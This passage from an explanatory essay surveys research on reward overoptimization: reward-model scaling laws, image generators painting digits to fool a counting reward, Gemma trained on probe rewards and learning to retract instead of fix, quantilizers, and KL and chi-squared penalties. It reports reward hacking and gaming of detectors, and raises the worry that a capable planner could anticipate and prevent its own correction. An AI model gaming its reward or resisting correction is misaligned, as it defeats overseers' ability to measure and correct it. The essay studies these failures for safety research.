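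Smaller chatbots and those kept closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Overoptimization occurred even though these chatbots had no separate detector to exploit, because training examples can teach a slightly wrong goal directly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. Their reward models were based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from a gold model with 70 billion. A formula they derived from information theory explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It held for different model sizes and levels of noise, and for both best-of-*n* and a method that makes high-scoring answers more probable without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

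The pattern has therefore held across different models. However, a gold model is itself a learned score with flaws. If it and the smaller reward models both overrate confident-sounding answers, false confidence will register as a real gain, and people's satisfaction may peak before the measured curve. A formula that fits the tested range also can't rule out a sudden failure beyond it. Researchers have tried to postpone the decline with ensembles of reward models and with adversarial training.

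### Image generators

Overoptimized pictures are easier to interpret than curves. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator that turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. They treated each step as an action and rewarded the finished picture. One reward came from a model trained to predict how beautiful people would rate a picture. Another measured how well a vision-language model's description of the picture matched the request.

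Moderate training improved the pictures, both by these measures and in the researchers' judgment, but with too much training the pictures lost recognizable content. In one experiment, the researchers asked for a certain number of animals and rewarded the generator when a vision-language model reported the right number. The generator learned to paint lettering that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals.

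Kevin Clark and colleagues trained image generators on learned scores in the same year, but they used the gradient of the score, which is much faster than trial and error. When they trained a generator for too long on predicted beauty, it produced very similar pictures for different requests.

Gradient ascent on pixels usually produces images that look like static, but these generators had learned to draw, so their images stayed orderly for longer as the score rose. The painted numbers contain the one feature that the detector responds to but not the animals that the researchers asked for, which is a small version of what Yudkowsky expects from an AI whose goal is smiles.

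### Rewards from a model's internal features

In Byrnes's plan, the score comes from a concept inside the AI's own world model. The closest experiment so far is by the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, to correct its own false statements. Checking such statements normally takes a stronger model with web search. But a language model's internal activity can indicate that a statement is doubtful even when the model can't express that doubt in its output.

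Gemma wrote long factual answers to about 20,000 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web to check roughly 5 million claims in these answers and found 23% unsupported. Prasad and colleagues used the results to train probes that read Gemma's internal activity and flag claims that are probably false.

When the probes flag a claim, the program prompts Gemma to maintain, correct or retract it. Two further probes, trained on about 630,000 attempts that Gemini had graded, estimate whether a correction or retraction succeeded. Their estimate is the main part of the reward.

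The most important control is that the reward probes are applied to the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model in training. Training can therefore raise the reward only by changing the text, not by changing how the network represents it. According to Byrnes, brains have a similar separation, in which rewards change desires but don't directly change beliefs.

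Prasad and colleagues also limited what a high probe score could earn:

- The original Gemma checked each correction or retraction. Illegible text received a penalty and vague text earned nothing, whatever the probe's estimate.
- The program cut off the probe's estimates at 0.95, so there was nothing to gain from pushing them higher.
- A penalty on KL divergence kept the model close to an earlier version of itself.

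With all parts of the system running, false claims fell by 58%. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and 13 from successful corrections and retractions. The remaining 35 came from the program inserting corrections while Gemma was writing, which led Gemma to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. With the same flagging and inserted corrections, the original Gemma's false claims fell by about 31%, so much of the benefit didn't depend on training Gemma to maximize the probes' score.

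The probes held up under all the optimization that the experiment applied. When the program picked among up to 256 of the original Gemma's attempts, results kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Picking from 256 attempts applies at most about 4.5 nats of optimization, and somewhat less in practice, because the program first chose between correcting and retracting by majority vote. In reinforcement learning, the share of false claims that Gemma fixed was still rising when training ended after 360 steps. The experiment therefore never reached the point where true value declines, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimization might change the result.

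The trained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original, so it hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Gemini picked its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, and scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed.

However, training made Gemma worse at handling true claims that the probes wrongly flag, which occur about once per answer. Before training, Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of these claims. Afterwards it stood by almost none and corrected or retracted the rest. Only good corrections and retractions were rewarded, so Gemma had no incentive to maintain a claim. The 58% figure is already net of the errors this introduced.

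Gemma also learned to earn reward easily by retracting false claims instead of fixing them. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes had flagged, up from 13%, but the share it fixed had fallen from about 4% to under 3%. Prasad and colleagues had expected retractions to be easier than fixes and had included a term that lowers the reward for retractions when they become too common. By the end of training, with the best of 32 attempts, Gemma fixed about 23% and correctly retracted 32%.

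The evaluation has the same weakness as the experiments with gold reward models, because Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results. If Gemini accepts a certain kind of false correction, the probes learn to accept it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire argues from this experiment and others that engineers can safely train on internal features if they avoid "fighting backprop" (backprop is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). If the training data require a concept and engineers only block the network's usual way of representing it, the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire expects better results when the desired behavior is easier to learn than a way around the probe. It reports that the probes in the Gemma experiment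 could still detect false claims in the trained model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it acknowledges that simpler versions of the method fail.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by the leader of a research team at Google DeepMind, offers some independent support. It argues that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so using internal features in training doesn't deserve a special ban. But it treats the main questions as open: how much harder a probe is to fool when the network gets no gradient through it, and whether engineers could always train a new probe afterwards.

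The greater danger, according to the post, is that repeatedly retraining the probe could produce a network that no probe can read. Repeated retraining was the remedy in VICE, but a network in training can change its own representations, whereas VICE's robot had no control over how the camera represented a mug. Goodfire's frozen copy should remove this danger, since its representations never change.

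Some commenters objected that engineers who train on internal features can no longer use them as an independent test for bad behavior. Goodfire's answer is to use different tools for training and testing, though it concedes that tools based on the same assumptions might fail together.

Another comment in the discussion compares a typical reward model to a probe on a network's last layer. If the comparison is right, chatbot developers have rewarded internal features for years without obviously ruining interpretability. It would also mean that the decline in the reward-model experiments could occur with Goodfire's probes under enough optimization pressure.

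### Whether language models are a guide to planners

Byrnes argued in 2026 that the sensible behavior of language models would not carry over to the agents he worries about. A coding assistant asked to make sure a file has no memory leaks usually doesn't delete all the code, even though an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes grants that it sometimes might, but he accepts that chatbots mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and he attributes this to imitation.

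In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that brains get their competence entirely from reinforcement learning, while language models get theirs largely from imitating human writing. A system that continues a text as a person would is likely to interpret an instruction as a person would. A reinforcement learner learns whatever behavior earns reward, and the method doesn't distinguish an ingenious solution from a loophole. Byrnes also thinks that imitation limits how far a system can go beyond existing human knowledge, so engineers who want more would have to give up the protection that imitation provides.

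In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imagined optimist objects that almost none of the minds we know, whether humans or language models, are ruthless. Byrnes replies that he is writing about a different kind of algorithm. He sees no more reason to expect it to resemble a language model than to expect a language model to resemble A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route.

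The experiments with robots partly fit his view. VICE's robots learned by trial and error with no human behavior to copy, and the real robot failed at every task when the classifier was fixed. But the simulated humanoid also had no human behavior to copy, and it learned to kneel from a description. Whether a reinforcement learner exploits its reward also depends on how good the detector is and what the learner can do.

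Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If they are right, experiments on language models are direct evidence about the systems that matter.

Byrnes's sharp contrast is also open to challenge, because developers now train language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues call this training critical to the models' success, particularly in mathematics and programming. Byrnes's explanation will look weaker if such models keep following instructions sensibly as this training grows, and stronger if they exploit their rewards more often.

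It is also unclear how limited imitation is. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Byrnes agrees that imitation is relatively safe, but their argument matters most if imitators can become very capable, which he doubts.

A critic of Byrnes pointed out that engineers could easily train a network to copy AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes agreed that a network could copy AlphaZero's play at any given moment, but he thinks the hard part would be copying the learning process that turns a strong player into a much stronger one. He thinks this process is what lets people and brain-like agents discover new things.

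Another critic suggested that people absorb much of their social behavior from their culture instead of learning it through rewards. If so, a brain-like agent might gain some of the protection that Byrnes attributes to imitation. Byrnes is skeptical of much of the developmental psychology behind this suggestion.

Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning seems to go well today because designers can switch off an agent that does something they didn't want, change the reward and try again. The researchers in these experiments could do this whenever a robot missed the coaster or a picture became incoherent. A capable planner might anticipate the correction and prevent it.

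## Choosing at random among the good options

Designers who might not get a second attempt could limit how hard the agent searches on the first. The agent could use a soft maximum, which is any rule that favors high-scoring options without always taking the highest-scoring one. This can make the agent less likely to pick an option that the detector badly overrates, though it doesn't correct the detector's errors.

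### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known soft maximum in 2015, when she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her quantilizer needs a score, a fraction *q* and a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the agent's position, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It decides in three steps:

1. Rank the options in the base distribution by score.
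2. Keep the highest-scoring options that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the base distribution.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer that can only choose options the base distribution contains. A program could approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 plans from the base distribution and picking at random among the best 100.

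The attraction of this rule is a guarantee with a very short proof. Suppose each option *x* has a hidden cost *c*(*x*) of zero or more, which the score leaves out. Let *D*(*x*) be the option's probability under the base distribution and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the quantilizer. Below the cutoff, *Q*(*x*) is zero. Above it, the quantilizer divides every base probability by *q*, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. (An option that straddles the cutoff gets less.) For every option, then,

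*Q*(*x*) ≤ *D*(*x*) / *q*

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*x*) and adding up over all options gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / *q*

According to MIRI's summary of the result, picking at random from the top 10% of options causes at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. The proof makes no assumption about how good the detector is, so the bound holds even if the most harmful options get the highest scores.

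Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. A rule breaks the guarantee if it picks any option more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does, because all the hidden harm might come from that option. Within this limit, a rule scores best by picking the top options as often as allowed and never picking the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-100 stays within the limit for *q* = 0.01, because an option can win only if one of the 100 draws produces it. With normally distributed scores, best-of-100 picks options that average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the quantilizer's picks average 2.67.

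The choice of *q* matters a great deal. In the earlier example where one option in a thousand had an extra error of +20, a quantilizer would do as follows:

| *q* | Chance of picking an option with the +20 error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

At *q* = 0.001, the options with the large error fill the whole top fraction. To avoid this, designers would have to know roughly how common such errors are, and they may never have seen one.

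### A thousand choices in a row

Suppose that people who do a certain job cause a disaster once in a million choices. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. If it makes 1,000 choices at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

or about one in ten. But this calculation assumes that every choice starts from a situation in which people would cause a disaster only once in a million times, and the quantilizer's earlier choices may have led somewhere else.

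Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, each giving the agent a little more control over its surroundings. If a person would take the unusual action one time in 100 at each step, they would complete the sequence with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if each of these actions also has the highest score at its step, it fills the top 1% by itself. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately from the top 1% is then certain to take all ten and cause the disaster.

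An agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation that may come up. It picks one at random from the top 1% of the policies people might follow. The ten-step disaster then has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁸. For disasters that a single action can cause, the bound is about the same as before. A person who makes 1,000 choices has a 0.1% chance of causing such a disaster, so the quantilizer has at most a 10% chance.

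Quantilizing the whole policy makes the agent much weaker than quantilizing each choice separately. Suppose the scores of the 1,000 choices are independent and normal. Quantilizing them separately gains 2.67 standard deviations per choice. Quantilizing the whole policy gains 2.67 standard deviations of the total score, but that standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of choices, so the average gain per choice is about 0.08 standard deviations. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

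### Hidden benefits and three tests

The proof also fails if options can have hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary options do 1,000 units of good, the other half do 1,000 units of harm, and the detector ignores both. The average hidden harm is zero, so the formula would imply that a quantilizer's hidden harm is also zero. But if the detector scores the harmful half higher, every option in the top 1% does 1,000 units of harm.

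Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out which rule has the best guarantee in each case:

- If hidden benefits have an upper limit, quantilizing is best. With a limit of *c*, the guarantee for *q* = 0.01 becomes weaker by 99*c*.
- If hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits don't, either maximizing or imitating is best, and nothing in between is.
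- If neither has a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution guarantees anything.

A detector for human flourishing could easily miss benefits that ordinary plans bring without anyone intending them, such as leaving people free to change their minds later. Selecting plans by score might remove these benefits.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each scored by a deliberately flawed measure of the real goal. In Mountain Car, the player should drive out of a valley to a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball kept its ordinary score, but added a hidden cost for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and earns points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human games, out of 901 for Mountain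 Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

Reinforcement learners that maximized the flawed scores exploited them in all three games. The Hopper robot, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers always did better than these maximizers, but only the Hopper quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of all the human games. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Video Pinball was the only game where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of human games and learned to imitate the best ones imperfectly.

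These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Any agent that stays close to human behavior can easily avoid the maximizer's failures, so a quantilizer is worth using only if it also outperforms the humans.

### Sampling in proportion to the exponential of the score

A quantilizer treats everything above its cutoff alike. Another soft maximum gives every option some chance and raises that chance smoothly with the score:

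*P*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) × exp(score(*x*) / *T*) / *Z*

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature *T* determines how strongly the agent favors high scores. At a very high temperature, the agent follows the base distribution, and near zero it almost always takes the highest-scoring option. If two options are equally likely under the base distribution and one scores one point higher, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose it over the other at *T* = 1 and 22,026 times as likely at *T* = 0.1.

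Developers of chatbots already aim for this distribution, usually without describing it that way. They train a chatbot to earn a high score and subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the chatbot they started with:

average score − *T* × KL divergence from the base distribution

To see that the exponential rule maximizes this quantity, write *P*\* for the distribution above and rearrange its formula:

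score(*x*) = *T* log(*P*\*(*x*) / *D*(*x*)) + *T* log *Z*

Substituting this into the penalized score of any distribution *P* gives

*T* log *Z* − *T* × (KL divergence of *P* from *P*\*)

The first term is fixed and the second is never positive, so an agent does best by making *P* equal to *P*\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as updating a belief. The base distribution is the prior, the score is evidence about which outputs are good, and *P*\* is the posterior.

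If true value and error are independent, this rule shifts their distributions separately, because the exponential of a sum is a product. A large error therefore doesn't reduce the expected true value of the chosen option. In the example with the +20 errors, the expected true value is 1/*T*. At *T* = 1 it is 1, even though the agent picks an option with the large error more than 99.999% of the time.

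That last figure is alarming if the detector's largest errors fall on the worst options. Exponential sampling has no fixed limit on how far it can raise an option's probability above that in the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution produces a disastrous plan once in a billion times, and the plan scores 30 points above the rest. At *T* = 1, the agent multiplies the plan's probability relative to the others by about 10¹³ and is nearly certain to choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10 million times, whatever its score.

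Bounded scores restore a limit. If scores run from 0 to 1 and *T* is 0.1, the multiplier can't exceed 22,026.

### High scores at almost no divergence

A KL penalty can fail even more completely when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of options drawn from the base distribution have a heavy tail, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from that distribution arbitrarily small.

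An agent can raise its average score with little KL divergence from its normal behavior by acting normally almost all the time and occasionally picking an option with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that an ordinary option scores above a large number *t* is 1/*t*³, and the agent wants to raise its average by about 100 points. Options that score over a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and the agent could pick one of them once in 10,000 choices. The KL divergence would be about 0.003 nats. If it instead picks an option that scores over a billion once in 10 million choices, the divergence falls to about 0.000005 nats. The required frequency is inversely proportional to the score, while the penalty for each use grows only with the logarithm of how rare the option is.

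If the enormous scores come from errors and true value has a light tail, such an agent is no more useful on average than the base distribution. In the exponential formula, *Z* is then infinite at every temperature, so no best distribution exists.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find exactly this strategy. They think a KL penalty might also lead an agent to let both the score and the divergence grow, which could raise true value too. But they think true value would probably end up near its starting level if engineers capped the divergence. To raise its score further under the cap, the agent would have to make its rare exploits more extreme and reduce divergence elsewhere, most efficiently by lowering the quality of its ordinary behavior.

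Current reward models don't seem to have such exploits. In the direct search for high-scoring strings, the best string was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points on average. Capping the score would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

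A quantilizer keeps its guarantee when scores are heavy-tailed, because the proof doesn't depend on how large the scores are. But if *q* is very small, it may gain nothing, like any agent that selects strongly for high scores when the scores are heavy-tailed.

### Imitators that can't rule things out

Both rules need a base distribution, and nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do. Engineers would instead train a model to imitate people and use its distribution. The guarantee then refers to what the imitator might do, which can differ from what people would do.

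*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an imitator can differ from the people it imitates. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but an imitator with limited data gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may then take it up to 10% of the time. Even an agent that copies the imitator exactly, and so has zero KL divergence from it, has infinite KL divergence from the people.

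A careful imitator should make such errors in unfamiliar situations, because it can't know what people would do there. Cohen and colleagues prove a result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. Its hypotheses include both "people behave like this" and "people behave like this until some new event happens, and then do whatever gets the highest score".

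The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event happens, so earlier data cannot favor either one. The second has less weight only because it takes longer to state. If it needs 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize its score for the rest of its existence, with a total penalty of at most about 14 nats.

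More training data helps very little, because it makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet only slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

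No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. In a written conversation, an agent played a teacher and unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positively a small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

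The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the transcripts of unmodified Mixtral better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7% with the 20-nat agents.

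A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. Lengthening the conversation with the same budget never made the agent more ordinary, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more frequent. Engineers who watch only the divergence per word could miss this.

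The experiment confirms that an imitator can assign relatively high probability to simple, inhuman behavior. It doesn't confirm the theory's more worrying claim that the behavior gets this probability *because* it maximizes the score.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to people. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they could not test it.

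They also considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, but this turned out worse. Under such a limit, an agent raises the probability of only those actions that maximize its score, relative to the base distribution, even if that distribution perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

### Penalizing rare options more heavily

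Chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure than KL divergence. It is the average of *P*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) over the options the agent picks, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so occasionally picking a very rare option barely raises it. Suppose an agent picks an option 1% of the time that the base distribution produces once in 100 million times. The KL divergence is about 0.13 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

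This makes the heavy-tail trick expensive. An agent's gain in average score can't exceed

standard deviation of ordinary scores × √(chi-squared divergence)

In the example above, raising the average by 100 points through scores above a million requires a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion. The limit fails only if ordinary scores have a tail so heavy that their standard deviation is not finite.

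Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true value. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true value among ordinary options, and measure each gain over the base distribution in standard deviations. Then

gain in true value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence)) / *r*

The errors may depend on true value in any way, so the guarantee covers detectors that overrate the worst options. For a quantilizer, the chi-squared divergence is 1/*q* − 1. With normally distributed scores, one can work out how good a detector must be before the formula guarantees any improvement on the base distribution:

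| *q* | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.994 |

These requirements cover the worst case. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, where the correlation is only 0.71, searching harder always helps, but the formula would guarantee an improvement only down to about the top fifth of options. A designer who knows nothing about the errors except the correlation has no grounds for narrowing the choice further.

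Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments with scores that agents can exploit. In one, a traffic simulator, self-driving cars were supposed to keep commutes short but were scored on average speed. Without a penalty, they blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved freely.

The researchers also distinguished penalties on actions from penalties on the situations those actions lead to. In one example, an agent managed insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its score rewarded saving money, so it gave slightly less insulin than usual each time. Each action looked normal, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations guards against this, much as quantilizing whole policies guards against a disaster that takes ten steps.

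The table gives median true value over five runs, and higher is better. The last column penalizes unusual combinations of situation and action.

| Environment | Base distribution | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
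| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Any penalty was far better than none. For insulin, the penalty gave a large improvement when applied to situations but none when applied to actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24. For the chatbot, where actions and situations coincide, chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13.

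These figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that worked best for each one. Finding that strength requires measuring true value, which designers of a real system can't do directly. The theory suggests a strength of √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the score, which is 0.8 standard deviations when the correlation *r* is 0.6 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. Designers could estimate the correlation by having people judge a sample of ordinary options. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same theoretical framework.

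For a single choice, the rule that maximizes the average score minus *β* times the chi-squared divergence (halved, by one convention) has a simple form:

*P*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) × max(0, (score(*x*) − *λ*) / *β*)

Options that score below *λ* are never chosen, and above it the multiplier rises linearly with the score. The rule therefore lies between a quantilizer, whose multiplier is the same for everything above the cutoff, and exponential sampling. The constant *λ* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

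Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this rule to choose among a language model's answers. They measure how far the result falls short of a strategy one would like to match. With a well-chosen *β*, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√*C* × (typical error of the score on ordinary answers)

where *C* measures how rare the desired answers are. If they make up one ordinary answer in 10,000, *C* is 10,000 and the detector's typical error counts 100 times. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, except by a constant factor. Exponential sampling can miss this standard at every temperature, and best-of-*n* gets worse without limit in the worst case as *n* grows.

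They compared their method with best-of-*n* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As best-of-*n* considered more answers, its accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method kept its gains. An engineer can therefore use more computing power with the new method without guessing when to stop, but must still choose a sensible value for *β*.

### A larger target and a weaker agent

The researcher Jeremy Gillen has argued that more learned value functions are good enough under soft optimization. A maximizer is safe only if the single best-scoring option is good. A quantilizer sampling from the top 1% needs only nearly all of those options to be good and the rest not to be catastrophic, and many more detectors meet that condition. For example, the detector with the +20 errors produces a respectable result at *q* = 0.01 but a worthless one at *q* = 0.001.

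Choosing at random among the top-scoring plans doesn't help if the detector is wrong about all of them. For example, if every plan in the top 1% would freeze human society in its present state, a random pick from that group is no safer than the highest-scoring plan. Byrnes's worry is partly of this kind, since many different plans might score highly by preventing change.

The base distribution must make disasters very rare and useful plans reasonably common, and these two requirements conflict. Ordinary human behavior may meet the first, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely as a person to come up with any particular idea. If an engineer of Tesla's time would have come up with the three-phase motor once in a trillion attempts, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10 billion.

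Designers could lower *q* to get more from the agent, and competition would give them a reason to. Each reduction would add only a little risk, so they might not notice they had gone too far until the top fraction consisted mostly of errors.

### When the planner supplies its own ideas

Byrnes's agent gets its plans from its thought generator rather than from a model of human behavior, so a soft maximum would choose among the planner's own ideas. This avoids much of the loss of capability, because the top 1% of a brilliant planner's ideas may be nearly as good as the best one. But it also removes the main reason to trust the base distribution, because people have a long record of how often they cause disasters, which a new kind of planner lacks.

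If the generator proposes a badly overrated plan once in a billion tries, as before, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing one. That is 100 times lower than the chance for a maximizer that considers 10,000 plans. But if training the generator on high-scoring plans raises the rate to one in a thousand, the quantilizer may choose such a plan up to 10% of the time. Training has then moved the search for high scores into the generator, where the quantilizer does not limit it.

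Counting ideas also lets a planner make a dangerous plan a thousand times as common in its base distribution by producing a thousand slight variations of it. This can happen unintentionally, since Byrnes's agent would naturally dwell on whatever it finds appealing.

MIRI's announcement suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a maximizer if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution. It would be a bizarre thing for a human clerk to do, but an AI that has learned how much searching harder improves its plans might often think of building something that searches harder.

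The planner would also have to apply the soft maximum to complete plans. If an agent builds a plan one thought at a time and picks each thought from the top 1%, it can assemble a plan that its generator would almost never have proposed as a whole. Quantilizing single actions is the same mistake.

A soft maximum offers the most protection if engineers freeze the generator before attaching any reward to the concept, have it propose complete plans, and measure how often those plans are disastrous. If people inspected 3 million plans and found no disasters, they could be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. At that rate, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 decisions. But the inspectors would have to recognize a disastrous plan from its description, and the estimate would apply only to the kinds of situations in which they had tested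 the generator.

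## Stopping at good enough

A soft maximum still favors higher scores. Designers could instead tell the agent that a certain score is enough. If the best ordinary scenes of human flourishing score about 0.7, a score of 0.9 may well reflect a detector error rather than a better life, and the agent doesn't need to reach it.

Engineers could build this in three ways:

- With a **capped score**, everything above 0.7 counts as 0.7, and the agent maximizes the average of min(score, 0.7).
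- With a **threshold**, the agent accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.7.
- With a **target**, the agent looks for a plan whose expected score is 0.7, or close to it, and counts overshooting as a miss.

If the agent knows exactly what each plan leads to, all three designs allow an ordinary plan that scores 0.7. They differ when outcomes are uncertain. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that needs nine paperclips and can take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them. The gamble produces ten paperclips on average, so it passes a threshold of nine. If the score is capped at nine paperclips, the gamble is worth almost nothing, and the agent makes nine paperclips instead.

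### A capped score and the pursuit of certainty

Yudkowsky uses the cauldron to show that an agent may still choose an extreme plan when its score is capped. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water doesn't raise the score, but the agent can still make success more certain. Pouring in four buckets might work 99.9% of the time. The agent could also build copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down or someone removes water. If this raises the probability of success to 99.99%, a maximizer prefers it.

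The cap does make the gain from building copies much smaller. They add only 0.0009 to the expected score, so even a small penalty for building machines would outweigh that gain. But a penalty on machines blocks only one extreme plan. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to define a general penalty on large impacts that captured what people mean by "large impact", and that some strange solutions wouldn't have a large impact.

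A cap on the flourishing detector would have the same weakness, because simulated households are easier to control than people. Suppose a plan to improve people's lives has a 90% chance of scoring 0.7 and otherwise scores 0.5, while a plan to replace people with a version of *The Sims* has a 99% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0. Without a cap, the simulation has the higher expected score, 0.891 to 0.68. With a cap at 0.7, its expected score is still higher, 0.693 to 0.68. The ordinary plan would score higher if its chance of reaching 0.7 rose to 97%. A cap therefore works best when ordinary plans are nearly certain to succeed.

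### A threshold and the plans that pass it

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficer that requires an expected score of 0.999 can fill the cauldron with four buckets and stop.

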